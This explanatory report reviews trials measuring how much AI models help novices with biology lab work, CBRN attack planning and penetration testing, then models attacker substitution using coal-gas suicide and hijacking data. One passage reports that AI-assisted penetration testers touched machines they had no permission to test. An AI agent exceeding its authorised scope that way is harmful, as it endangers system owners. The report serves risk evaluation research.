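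Some evidence suggests that AI could be a useful laboratory tutor. In one test, the leading model answered 43.8% of specialised questions about laboratory problems correctly, while virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own fields. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) cite this result in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, but conclude that AI has so far helped mainly with digital tasks and that carrying out physical work remains a substantial barrier. In a 2025 randomised trial, for example, novices with AI did not complete significantly more laboratory work than novices with only the internet.

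Bad advice may explain part of that result. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. In one task, 60 people with AI got as far as requesting materials, and only 12 succeeded. A lack of manual skill alone doesn't explain the failures, because 31 of the 60 used the wrong materials or the wrong method in their final attempt and would have failed however skilled they were. Among the 29 who made the right choices, 41% succeeded. That rate may overstate what the others could have achieved, since the people who chose correctly may also have been more capable. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the 2025 models' mistakes, so the older result may understate what a novice can do now.

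A patient tutor doesn't always help people learn. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 2,379 American undergraduates. In comparisons between sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, and students took less part in the course's online activities. The trial is only loosely comparable to misuse, because students need to know the subject afterwards, whereas an attacker only has to finish the task while the tutor is still available.

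### When saved time matters

Saving time with AI also does not always provide a large uplift. Suppose a project takes 1,000 hours, including 100 hours of reading. A model that cuts the reading to 10 hours makes that part ten times as fast but shortens the project by only 9%. If the user spends a quarter of the saved time checking the model's answers, the gain falls to about 7%.

Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, describes a survey of 637 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT. Of those who saved time with AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of the time saved checking the results. About 44% of all the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as physical experiments, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. The researchers recruited them through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of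 AI. The respondents had training and jobs in science, and an attacker without a laboratory would probably reach the physical bottleneck sooner and find it harder to get past.

Saving time adds risk only if it changes a factor in the expected-harm formula, for instance by keeping someone working alone from giving up. Amodei thinks the best objection to fears of AI-assisted biological attacks is that would-be attackers may not use the help, partly because most disturbed individuals may lack the patience for months of work even with a model to guide them. If so, cutting the work from six months to five might change almost nothing, but cutting it to a weekend could bring in people who would never have started.

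Some people would not attack however little time it took. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) gives the example of terrorist groups that depend on the local population for recruits and resources, and could lose both by killing indiscriminately.

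## Trials that compare AI users with people using the internet

Researchers can test whether AI adds anything to public information by running an uplift trial. They recruit people, randomly split them into two groups, give both groups the same task and let only one group use AI. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in skill, patience and everything else that affects the result. If the group with AI does better than luck would explain, the AI is probably the reason.

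In these trials, the baseline is whatever the control group, which doesn't get the AI being tested, is allowed to use. If its members have a web browser but no chatbot, the trial measures what AI adds to the internet. If they have an older chatbot, it measures what the newer one adds. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running such randomised controlled trials (RCTs), and found that the rules for control groups varied widely. Some groups had only basic internet search, while others could consult human experts or use specialised software.

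### The first studies

In an early and much-discussed exercise in an MIT classroom in 2023, people without scientific training questioned chatbots. Within an hour, the chatbots had named possible pandemic pathogens and suggested ways to obtain them. No control group attempted the same task with a search engine, so the exercise didn't measure how much the chatbots added to what people could find online.

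Two studies published in 2024 compared AI users with people using only the internet. In one, the research institute RAND had 15 teams plan a biological attack on paper, some with the internet alone and some with a language model as well. Experts judged how viable the plans were and found no significant difference. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) gives the p-value as 0.64, which means that if AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large 64% of the time. With so few teams, the study could have detected only a very large effect. The models dated from the summer of 2023, and they refused some of the teams' requests.

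OpenAI's study had 100 participants, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students, and used a research version of GPT-4 with weaker restrictions. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, biologists with access to the model scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher, but the differences were not statistically significant. Chan and colleagues describe the uplift as mild at most. If the pattern is real, people with training gained more than beginners.

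In both studies, people wrote plans and answers. Neither tested whether anyone could do the work.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of practical laboratory work, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. It randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and AI. Participants worked alone in four-hour sessions, five days a week, for eight weeks.

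The five tasks represented parts of the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but the virus was a harmless one that laboratories use to carry genes. Participants had to measure small volumes of liquid, grow human cells, assemble DNA, produce the virus and measure RNA. The middle three tasks formed the core of the trial. The researchers stated each task's goal but gave no instructions for reaching it. Participants chose their materials from a list that included useless ones, and they could try as often as they liked.

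Participants could go online only during sessions and on the study's own devices. The researchers blocked chatbots and AI search summaries for the internet group, who could read discussion forums but not post questions, and had no email or messaging. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off. Everyone took a four-hour course in using chatbots before the researchers divided them into groups. The people who judged the results did not know who had used AI. In a final survey, 4 of the 76 people in the internet group said they had occasionally used AI, and excluding them did not change any of the conclusions.

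Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. Growing cells came closest to significance, with 68.8% succeeding with AI and 55.3% without (p = 0.059, just above the usual threshold of 0.05). People with AI also succeeded at this task about six days sooner and in fewer attempts.

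Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap in growing cells was wider, at 79.7% against 62.5%, and statistically significant. But leaving out the people who dropped out weakens this evidence, because it loses some of the protection of random assignment.

Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 steps. For 21 of them, the share of participants who got that far was higher in the AI group. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site's summary for general readers, calls the results a positive trend. However, the 21 steps are not separate pieces of evidence, because a group that is ahead at one step will usually still be ahead at the next.

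### What nine successes can show

Fewer people finished than almost anyone had expected. The table compares the result with the assumption the researchers used to plan the trial and with a survey of subject experts and skilled forecasters.

| People completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast | 12.0% | 27.0% |
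| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The researchers wanted a 90% chance of detecting the improvement they expected, but so few participants succeeded that the trial was much less likely to detect any effect. If AI doubled the odds of finishing, raising the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would detect the improvement only 36% of the time. If AI tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the trial would still miss the improvement about one time in four.

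The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. The forecasters greatly overestimated how often novices would finish, with or without AI. But they expected AI to multiply the rate by 2.25 (27% divided by 12%), which is inside the interval, so the trial could not show that they were wrong about the ratio.

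Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that it helps at all. A fivefold benefit is very unlikely, at least for novices using AI models from mid-2025. The analysis deserves less weight because they did not plan it in advance, though other versions of the statistical model gave similar overall estimates.

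The trial also left out some of the hardest parts of a real project. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did the tasks separately rather than completing one project from start to finish. Someone starting from nothing would have to find money, space and supplies, and chatbots might help with those steps either more or less than they did in the laboratory.

More than half of the novices in the control group managed to grow cells with the internet alone, although biologists had thought of this as a skill that people learn from a mentor. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows what the hands should do. Over the weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

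### Larger gains on a computer

The effect was much larger in a trial of biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 57 novices worked on eight sets of problems, ranging from questions about virology to programming, and spent up to 13 hours on the longest. The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high for novices with AI as for those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy was about 5% with only the internet and just over 17% with AI, roughly three and a half times as high, so novices with AI still got most answers wrong.

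Both trials used much the same generation of models, so newer models can't explain why this effect was larger than Active Site's. Part of the difference arises because the control group's success rate limits how many times AI can multiply it. In growing cells, 55% of the control group succeeded, so even a perfect tool couldn't raise the success rate more than 1.8 times, whereas a 5% success rate leaves room for a twentyfold increase. Comparing odds removes this limit, but AI raised the odds of success in growing cells only about 1.8 times, still well short of 4.16.

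The rest of the gap probably comes from the nature of the work. On a computer-based task, the answer is the finished product, and a novice can copy it from the model. Many novices would have done better to copy more, since the best model working alone scored 49.2% on a set of molecular biology questions, while novices with AI scored 25.3%. In a laboratory, someone still has to carry out the model's answer by hand and wait days to find out whether it worked.

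On one of the eight sets, a virology design problem, AI gave no advantage. The control group scored 58.2% and the AI group 53.4%. The researchers had given everyone the published paper that described the key method, and they suspect that this removed the need to search the literature, where AI would have helped most. The result is useful evidence of what AI adds to public information, but it is weak because some participants' instructions lacked a required section and models sometimes refused to help.

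The novices with AI outscored experts without AI on three of the four question sets that the experts had answered. On a test of virology troubleshooting, for example, the novices scored 27.7% and the experts 22.2%. The comparison may overstate the novices' relative performance, since the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. It also doesn't show that the novices could have done an expert's job, because they were answering written questions and could copy from a model.

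A commentary on the two trials, *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), calls them the most rigorous attempts yet to ground the debate about AI and biological risk in evidence. Chan and colleagues warn against comparing such estimates directly, which is a reason not to average the two results into a single figure for uplift. They want future trials to measure separately how much AI helps people find information, plan experiments, solve problems, do the physical work and recover from failure.

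### Attack plans and computer networks

Gupta and colleagues ran a much larger trial for Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, in which 527 people with little relevant training wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks. People who weren't given an AI model had a traditional search engine instead, so the trial comes close to a direct comparison between a chatbot and a search engine. In the Active Site trial, by contrast, the AI group had both, so any gain came from adding AI to search.

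Experts scored the plans on measures including accuracy, completeness and chance of success, without knowing which ones involved AI. Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if the improvement was statistically significant and amounted to at least 10% of the scale. It also had to appear both when people wrote a plan with AI from the start and when they used AI to revise a plan they had written without it. Only radiological plans met these criteria. The researchers then added safeguards, and the model no longer met them in a second test.

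The model often gave expert-level instruction even where it added little over a search engine. Experts rated its instruction as expert-level in between 19% and 69% of the AI-assisted plans they assessed, depending on the type of weapon, and all four types exceeded the study's 10% limit. An assessment of only the quality of the model's help would have flagged all four types, whereas the comparison with a search engine flagged one.

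The requirements were strict, so the other three results don't rule out that AI gave some help. Gupta and colleagues measured the effect of revising with AI by comparing people's plans from the first day with the same people's plans after a second day with the model. No group spent a second day revising without it, so part of any improvement may have come from the extra time.

In computer security, the whole job is digital and an AI can do some of it directly. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied penetration testing, in which people attack a network with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. They matched 40 people in pairs, mainly by experience. One member of each pair, chosen at random, got an AI agent running on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The other could not use any language model. Each person had eight hours to test an identical practice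 network.

People with AI scored 66 points on average for the weaknesses they found, and people without it scored 27. The person with AI did better in 18 of the 20 pairs. Thirteen of the 20 AI users reached the internal part of the network, compared with 3 of the 20 others. The AI agent working alone scored 76 but never reached the internal machines. The best individual score, 158, came from someone without AI.

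The AI users were also more likely to cause accidental trouble. Fifteen of them tested machines they had no permission to touch, compared with two people in the other group. The average score doesn't reflect this, though these tests could seriously affect owners if they stopped the machines from working.

### What the control group hides

Many search engines now answer questions with AI, so "people using the internet" may be using AI too. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, warns that a control group meant to work without AI can still be exposed to it through these answers and through web pages written by AI. Active Site blocked AI answers, and the computer-based trial told its control group to use a search setting that leaves them out. These rules preserve the contrast between the groups, but fewer and fewer people use the internet without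 AI answers.

Suppose that novices succeed at a task 10% of the time with a search engine that has no AI answers, 15% with one that includes them and 20% with a chatbot. A trial will find that the chatbot doubles success if it blocks AI answers in the search group, but increases it by only one-third if it allows them. Blocking them gives something close to a pre-AI baseline, and allowing them gives a post-AI one. Readers need to know which baseline a trial used, and a report that mentions only "internet access" leaves that out.

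Security has the same problem. Yu and colleagues also surveyed 167 people with experience of penetration testing, and 95% had used AI tools for it in the past year. Comparing AI users with their no-AI group gives good evidence of how AI has changed the work, but little evidence of what a typical tester would lose if one model disappeared, since nearly all testers already use such tools and could try another.

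People in the control group can also cheat by secretly using AI, which makes uplift look smaller. One of the people Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected far more of this than in drug trials, where patients in the control group usually can't get the drug. If AI raises the success rate from 20% to 40% and a quarter of the control group secretly uses it, the control group will succeed 25% of the time, and the measured gain will shrink from 20 percentage points to 15. Researchers can lend out restricted laptops, keep the groups apart and let people admit to cheating afterwards without a penalty.

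Participants always know whether they have AI, which can also distort the results. People who expect AI to help may try harder when they get it, and people who don't get it may give up sooner. Researchers can hide group assignments from the people who grade the results, as Active Site did, but they can't hide them from participants because there is no placebo for a chatbot.

Trial participants may also use AI less well than real attackers would. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their experiment, and one of Paskov's interviewees thought a complete beginner might do much better after six months of practice. But Hong and colleagues found no sign that people who used AI more, or who uploaded more pictures, did better at growing cells. So more practice may help less than expected, unless people also learn to ask better questions and spot wrong answers.

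People who already know some biology may gain more. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 on average with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, although none of their designs was fully workable. Trials with experts are rarer because experts cost more and success is harder to define when the work is new. METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI systems can do, published reflections by an Active Site co-author, who considers such trials essential and wants researchers to start developing them now. Researchers cannot recruit actual terrorists, so they use students and professionals, who have different motives and much less to lose.

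A time limit can make the advantage of having AI look larger or smaller than it would be with more time. In growing cells, people with AI were mainly faster, so the internet group might have caught up in a longer trial. Few people finished the harder tasks, but the AI group had got further by the end, and with more time more of them might have finished than in the internet group. Eight weeks is long for an experiment, but someone working outside one might be prepared to spend a year.

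The tested models also become outdated. Four new leading models came out during the Active Site trial, according to METR, and the results appeared about six months after the last session. Rodriguez and colleagues traced many of the failures to wrong advice that newer models no longer give, so a repeat with 2026 models might well find more uplift. A model can also change during a trial. One of Paskov's interviewees noticed that the same model had begun to refuse more requests, so people who start late may get different behavior from it than people who start early.

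The experts Paskov and colleagues interviewed proposed that developers give researchers fixed versions of their models for the length of a study. They also recommended that researchers state which older tools the AI is supposed to replace. One interviewee pointed out that a trial measures how well people use AI today, while a company deciding whether to release a model needs to know how well people will use it after several years of practice. Knowing this matters even more for models with published weights.

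Companies usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so they rely mostly on tests that are quicker than trials. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes three biology tests from OpenAI's report on its model GPT-6.2, two of them OpenAI's own and one from Sequitur Research. They measure how well the model predicts the results of experiments, invents methods of analysis and runs a simulated laboratory without a human user. Such tests can be repeated for every new model, but they have no control group and can't measure how much a person gains from using the model.

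METR's post suggests running large trials about twice a year to check whether the quick tests are still a good guide. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, comparable to the cost of developing a leading set of biology questions, and adding another model to a trial costs little once the participants are in place. Finding skilled people to run the trials is a greater obstacle, since the Active Site trial took a team of four more than a year. The post acknowledges that the plan works only if a company can still tighten its safeguards after a bad result, which rules out models whose weights are already public.

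*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), based on a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues that uplift studies should describe how AI changes people's behaviour rather than formally test whether uplift occurred. Such descriptions are useful. Chat transcripts, for example, showed how often bad advice held back Active Site's novices. But a company that has promised stronger protection above a certain level of risk also needs to know how large the effect is. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to work out common limits for the industry. They produced an illustrative calculation for cyberattacks but found the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support a number.

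## When attackers can switch to another means

In a trial, the researchers decide what the control group may use, but attackers who can't get a particular AI model choose for themselves. They may turn to another model, hire an expert, buy attack software, make do with a search engine or give up. The risk the model adds depends on how many attackers would choose each option and how well each one works.

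### Perfect and imperfect substitutes

A perfect substitute would cost the attacker no more than the model, need no more skill, work as reliably and as fast, handle as many targets and carry no greater risk of getting caught. Few real substitutes meet all six conditions. An expert may be more reliable than the model but costs more and can work on only a few targets at once. An open-weight model on the attacker's own computer carries less risk of getting caught, but a large one needs expensive hardware.

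How much these differences matter depends on the attacker. Someone planning a single attack on one company may not care about scale, while a fraudster who sends thousands of messages a day may care mostly about scale. A tool that works only at small scale can therefore be a good substitute for the first attacker but useless to the second.

### The share who would switch

Gross uplift here means the extra harm that attackers do with the model, compared with a world in which they had neither the model nor anything like it. Suppose that a share s of them would otherwise have used an equally good substitute, and just as often. The model makes no difference to what those attackers achieve, so only the rest of the gross uplift counts:

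marginal risk = (1 − s) × gross uplift

In the earlier invented example, the gross uplift is the ten attacks a year that the new model added to the tools of 2023.

| Share who would switch (s) | Extra attacks a year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 |

The earlier comparison with an equally good rival model gave a marginal risk of zero because it assumed that everyone would switch (s = 1). If one novice in ten didn't switch, the new model would add one attack a year.

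Small errors in s matter most when s is high. Raising s from 0.5 to 0.59 cuts the marginal risk by 18%, but raising s from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts it by 90%. Nobody can estimate s that precisely, so "almost anyone could get this elsewhere" might mean one extra attack a year or one every ten years. The marginal risk can also be large even when s is high. If a model's gross uplift were 10,000 expected deaths, an s of 0.99 would still leave 100.

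For an imperfect substitute, the formula needs one more factor. Let q be the uplift from the substitute as a fraction of the uplift from the model:

marginal risk = (1 − s × q) × gross uplift

The open-weight model in the example added nine attacks and the new model added ten, so q is 0.9. If 90% of the novices would switch to the open-weight model, the new model adds 1.9 attacks a year, nearly twice as many as it would if the substitute were perfect. q is also lower when the substitute is slow or expensive, because people who use it make fewer attempts.

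### States, criminal groups and lone novices

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. All six affect s. An intelligence agency with its own specialists and years to work could do most of what a model helps with anyway, so its s may be close to 0.99. A criminal group can buy help, but only if the attack will earn enough to cover the cost. A lone novice may not know that a substitute exists, and may lose interest after a few failures.

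These are tendencies, and some states are short of experts. Zhang notes that in February 2026 Anthropic could not rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. The value of s also depends on the substitute. For a novice, s may be close to zero if the substitute is a hired expert and quite high if it is another chatbot.

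Suppose that states account for one of the ten extra attacks in the example, criminal groups for three and novices for six, and that s is 0.99, 0.9 and 0.5 respectively. The marginal risk is then 0.01 + 0.3 + 3, about 3.3 attacks a year, and novices account for 91% of it. Using the states' value of s for all three groups would give 0.1 attacks a year. Each attack by a novice may do less harm, so a full estimate would weight attacks by harm, but it would still need a separate estimate of s for each group. Zhang complains that developers routinely leave their assumptions about attackers unstated.

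### Hired experts and attack software

The price of a substitute affects both who can use it and which victims are worth attacking. Suppose, again with invented prices, that an expert charges a criminal group $5,000 for a usable flaw, and that the group completes 2% of the attacks for which it has one. The group then spends $250,000 on flaws for each successful attack, so only rich victims are worth attacking. The open-weight model in the example costs $15 per program and finds a flaw in 55% of them, so each flaw costs about $27 and each successful attack about $1,400. At these prices, the group could hire an expert instead of using the model to attack a bank, but the expert would cost too much for an attack on a dentist's office.

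An expert's time is limited too, so a group that wants to examine a thousand programs in a week would need to find and trust many experts. Even a rich group may recruit the wrong ones, as Aum Shinrikyo did.

Ready-made attack software removes some of these problems, since the buyer needs less skill and can use it on many targets. But it often relies on flaws that other people have already found, and once developers have fixed those flaws, it works only on victims who haven't installed the update. It may be nearly as good as an AI model that finds new flaws if the target organisation runs old software, but it is a poor substitute if the organisation updates promptly.

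### When a riskier model already exists

For many attackers, the closest substitute for an AI model is another AI model. Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) asked when a company could weaken its safeguards to match those of an equally capable rival without increasing the risk of misuse. They name three conditions but don't claim the list is complete.

Attackers can switch to a rival's riskier model only if they know it exists. GovAI calls the assumption that they know "questionable", because information about a model's dangerous abilities may not be public. An attacker may use the most famous model instead, and weakening its safeguards makes that attacker more likely to succeed.

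Switching must also take little effort or money. GovAI rates this "questionable" too, although it thinks switching is probably easy and inexpensive in most cases. The main exception is moving from a model that runs on a company's servers to an open-weight one, because the attacker may have to install the new model and find enough computing power to run it.

The third condition is that attackers gain nothing extra from using both models. GovAI considers this "unlikely", since models with different strengths may achieve more together than either could alone.

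The first two conditions determine s. If 90% of attackers know about the rival's model and 90% of those would switch to it, s is 0.81, and 19% of the gross uplift remains. The formula does not cover the third condition, because a useful combination adds risk even if everyone would switch. GovAI's verdicts are reasoned judgements rather than measurements. The first verdict may be too cautious for models that have been public for some time, since people who want a model with weak safeguards can ask each other online.

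None of this applies to accidents, such as a chatbot giving dangerous health advice. Williams and colleagues expect such harms to grow with the number of people exposed.

### Coal gas and suicide

The belief that people who lose one means will simply use another is much older than AI, and researchers have tested it in other fields. The best-known case is suicide in Britain, where homes in the early 1960s still used gas that contained carbon monoxide. Suppliers gradually replaced it with safer gas. Clarke and Mayhew (1988) report in *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* that annual suicides in England and Wales fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while continuing to rise in most other European countries. Domestic gas accounted for 40% of the deaths in 1963 and almost none in 1975.

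We can roughly estimate s from these figures. Gas suicides fell by about 2,290 and the total by about 2,020, so suicides by other methods rose by about 270. Even if all 270 were people who would otherwise have used gas, only about 12% switched. This assumes that suicides by other methods would have stayed level if the gas had not changed.

Other figures are consistent with more switching. *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* (Lim, Buckley and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 62 studies from 26 countries. It reports that in England and Wales the rate of gas suicides fell by 93% and the rate for other methods rose by 28%. If gas accounted for 40% of suicides at the start, the rise in other methods would offset about 45% of the fall in gas suicides.

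The response also varied between groups. Kreitman (1976), in *The coal gas story*, found that gas suicides fell among men and women of all ages, while suicides by other methods generally rose, markedly in some groups. *Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975–2012* describes switching in England and Wales as most apparent among women and younger men. An average s can therefore hide large differences even among people who lost access to the same thing at the same time.

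Researchers disagree more about other countries. In the Netherlands, gas suicides almost disappeared between 1962 and 1973, yet the overall suicide rate rose by 31%. Switching can explain at most about 40% of the increase in suicides by other methods, because these rose by 34 per million people while gas suicides fell by less than 14 per million. Clarke and Mayhew, in *Crime as Opportunity*, concluded that the increase in other methods there and in Scotland merely coincided with the change of gas and hid its benefit.

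Unemployment is one possible cause of such increases. Kreitman and Platt, in *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain*, found a correlation of 0.88 between unemployment and suicides by methods other than gas from 1955 to 1980. This is only suggestive, because two figures that both rise over time will correlate even if neither affects the other. From 1964 to 1974, the correlation was 0.70.

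Lim and colleagues also compared 29 restrictions on gas, pesticides, medicines and car exhaust. If people had always switched completely, suicides by other methods would have risen as much as suicides by the restricted poison fell, giving a slope of −1 between the two changes. The slope was −0.06 (95% interval −0.25 to 0.14), and they attribute the changes in other methods to unrelated trends, but their comparison didn't adjust for trends that had begun before each restriction. In *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, an overview of 20 reviews, Steeg, Ledden and colleagues (2025) still report evidence of switching after the changes to domestic gas and car exhaust.

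*Controlling Access to Suicide Means* nevertheless gives reasons to think complete switching is unlikely. Suicidal crises are usually short, and many people prefer one method, so a delay can save a life. Some people who switch survive because the other method is less lethal.

### Metal detectors and hijackings

The second case involves people who set out to harm others. US airports began screening passengers with metal detectors in January 1973, and airports in other countries soon did the same. Before then, the world had averaged more than 16 aircraft hijackings a quarter, according to *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism* (Sandler, 2003).

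Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, studied quarterly figures on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988. By their estimates, which Sandler later summarized, there were 14 fewer hijackings a quarter after airports introduced metal detectors, but almost 12 more other hostage-takings and 7 more assassinations. Threats also became less common, so these three figures don't add up to the total change. In Bocchino's University of Alabama article, *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Enders said that kidnappings and other hostage-takings replaced hijackings one for one.

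The new attacks could be worse than the old ones. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2023) reports that kidnappings in the 1970s caused more casualties than hijackings. In the formula, q can then be greater than 1, and if enough attackers switch, removing the first means increases total harm. Something similar may have happened after the US government fortified its embassies in 1976. Attacks on US diplomatic targets fell from about eight a quarter to just over three, but assassinations of officials outside the protected buildings increased.

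The evidence that hijackers switched is weaker than it appears from these numbers. In 2006, Lum, Kennedy and Sherley pooled five studies of airport security. The US Justice Department's CrimeSolutions website summarises their results as about 6 fewer hijackings and 7 more attacks of other kinds per period, with no significant change in the two combined. That is consistent with complete switching, but also with a real fall in total attacks that the data were too noisy to reveal. Their review, *Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies*, found only seven moderately rigorous evaluations among more than 20,000 studies of terrorism.

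Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, raise a more serious problem. In records of 1,101 attempted hijackings, they found that metal detectors and police at checkpoints made new attempts less likely. But when they separated hijackers by motive, the security policies significantly reduced only the hijackings that were not terrorism. If terrorists went on hijacking planes about as often as before, the detectors can't have pushed many of them into kidnapping. However, there may have been too few terrorist cases to show a fall.

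Many hijackers of the period wanted a flight to Cuba or a ransom, and most of them probably would not have taken up assassination instead. An estimate by the economist William Landes, quoted by Dugan and colleagues, suggests that some of them stopped. Landes calculated that without screening, and with the lower arrest rate of 1972, there would have been 41 to 67 more hijackings between 1973 and 1976, mainly of US aircraft, whereas only 11 took place. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler count a diversion to Cuba as international terrorism if the hijacker had a political purpose, including asylum, so the two sides also disagree partly about who was a terrorist.

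Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall (2018), in *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism*, later tested whether tighter security in the United States after the attacks of September 11, 2001 had led terrorists to switch to easier targets. If it had, attacks on American targets abroad should have increased, but the data did not support this prediction.

Hijackers also learned to get past the detectors. By the early 1980s, some were carrying plastic guns or bottles of liquid that they said would burn. Attackers need time to find a way around a restriction, so an estimate of s made soon after it takes effect may be too low.

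### What carries over to AI

Neither case gives a value of s for AI. Moving from one chatbot to another can take minutes and requires no change of plan, so attackers probably switch between similar models more readily than people switched from gas to other methods of suicide. Replacing a chatbot with a hired expert, or one kind of attack with another, is a much bigger change. The older evidence is more useful for these switches, and it gives little support for assuming that every attacker would make them.

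The explanations for why suicidal people often don't switch to another method fit only some attackers. Someone who is angry at a former partner and wants to make a fake intimate image of them may drop the idea if the first app refuses. A group that has prepared an attack for a year has more reason to look for another way, as attackers apparently did when they waited for diplomats to leave their embassies.

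The effect of a restriction also depends on how widely it applies. Suppliers made the gas safe in every home, so people couldn't get the old kind from a neighbour. If a single company withholds a model, equally good ones may remain available. A closer parallel to that situation is the catalytic converter, which removes most of the carbon monoxide from car exhaust. Governments required it only in new cars. Lim and colleagues found that after the requirement, exhaust suicides fell by 58% in England and Wales but rose by 36% in Australia. The coal gas case is therefore better evidence about restricting a skill across the whole industry than about one company's decision.

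Both cases also show why it is important to count total harm. Counting only hijackings would make the metal detectors look like a clear success. Steeg and colleagues cite figures showing that barriers at bridges and cliffs reduced suicides there by 86%, but that suicides by jumping at nearby sites rose by 44%. Lim and colleagues put the net fall in suicides by jumping at 28%. Similarly, an AI company that sees fewer dangerous requests after blocking malicious users can't tell from that drop whether the users who left have stopped or are continuing elsewhere.

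Trials could help fill this gap if researchers gave the control group a budget and a deadline and let its members find their own substitute for the model, instead of telling them which tools to use. Researchers could then measure how many people found a substitute, what it cost them and how well it worked, but not how many real attackers would bother to look for one.

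## When one skill makes others more dangerous

Substitutes reduce the risk that an AI skill adds, and complements increase it. A complement is a skill, tool or resource that makes another more useful when someone combines them. Complements matter most when every step of a multi-step task has to work, because help with one step does little for an attacker who fails at the next.

### The hardest step

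Imagine an attack with five necessary steps. Attackers complete each of the first four 90% of the time, but the fifth only 5% of the time. The whole attack then succeeds 3.3% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05). The table shows what different kinds of AI help would do.

| What AI improves | Overall success | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.3% | – |
| One easy step, from 90% to 100% | 3.6% | 0.4 |
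| All four easy steps, to 100% | 5% | 1.7 |
| The hard step, from 5% to 50% | 33% | 30 |

The fifth step is the bottleneck, meaning it limits the chance of success the most. If a model made all four easy steps certain to succeed, attackers would still fail 19 times out of 20. A model that doubled the chance of success at the hard step, from 5% to 10%, would help them more, because the overall success rate would double to 6.6%. A skill's marginal risk therefore depends largely on whether it helps with the bottleneck, which a high test score alone doesn't show.

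Bottlenecks also move. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post by the research group SaferAI, measures how much of an attack's difficulty lies in each step:

share of difficulty = log(1 ÷ the step's chance of success) ÷ the sum of these logarithms for all steps

In the example, the hard step accounts for 88% of the difficulty. Once AI raises that step's chance of success to 50%, its share falls to 62%, and help with the easy steps makes more difference. Making one easy step certain to succeed then adds 3.6 percentage points to the overall chance of success, instead of 0.4.

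A step can also be a bottleneck because it uses a lot of resources. Murray and colleagues describe an approach that counts a step as a bottleneck if it takes at least 10% of an attack's resources. A model that finishes such a step in an hour may not make each attempt more likely to succeed, but it lets attackers try more often.

If defenders halve attackers' chance of completing any necessary step, they halve the attackers' overall chance of success, however easy that step was. The step where AI adds the most risk is therefore not always the best one to defend.

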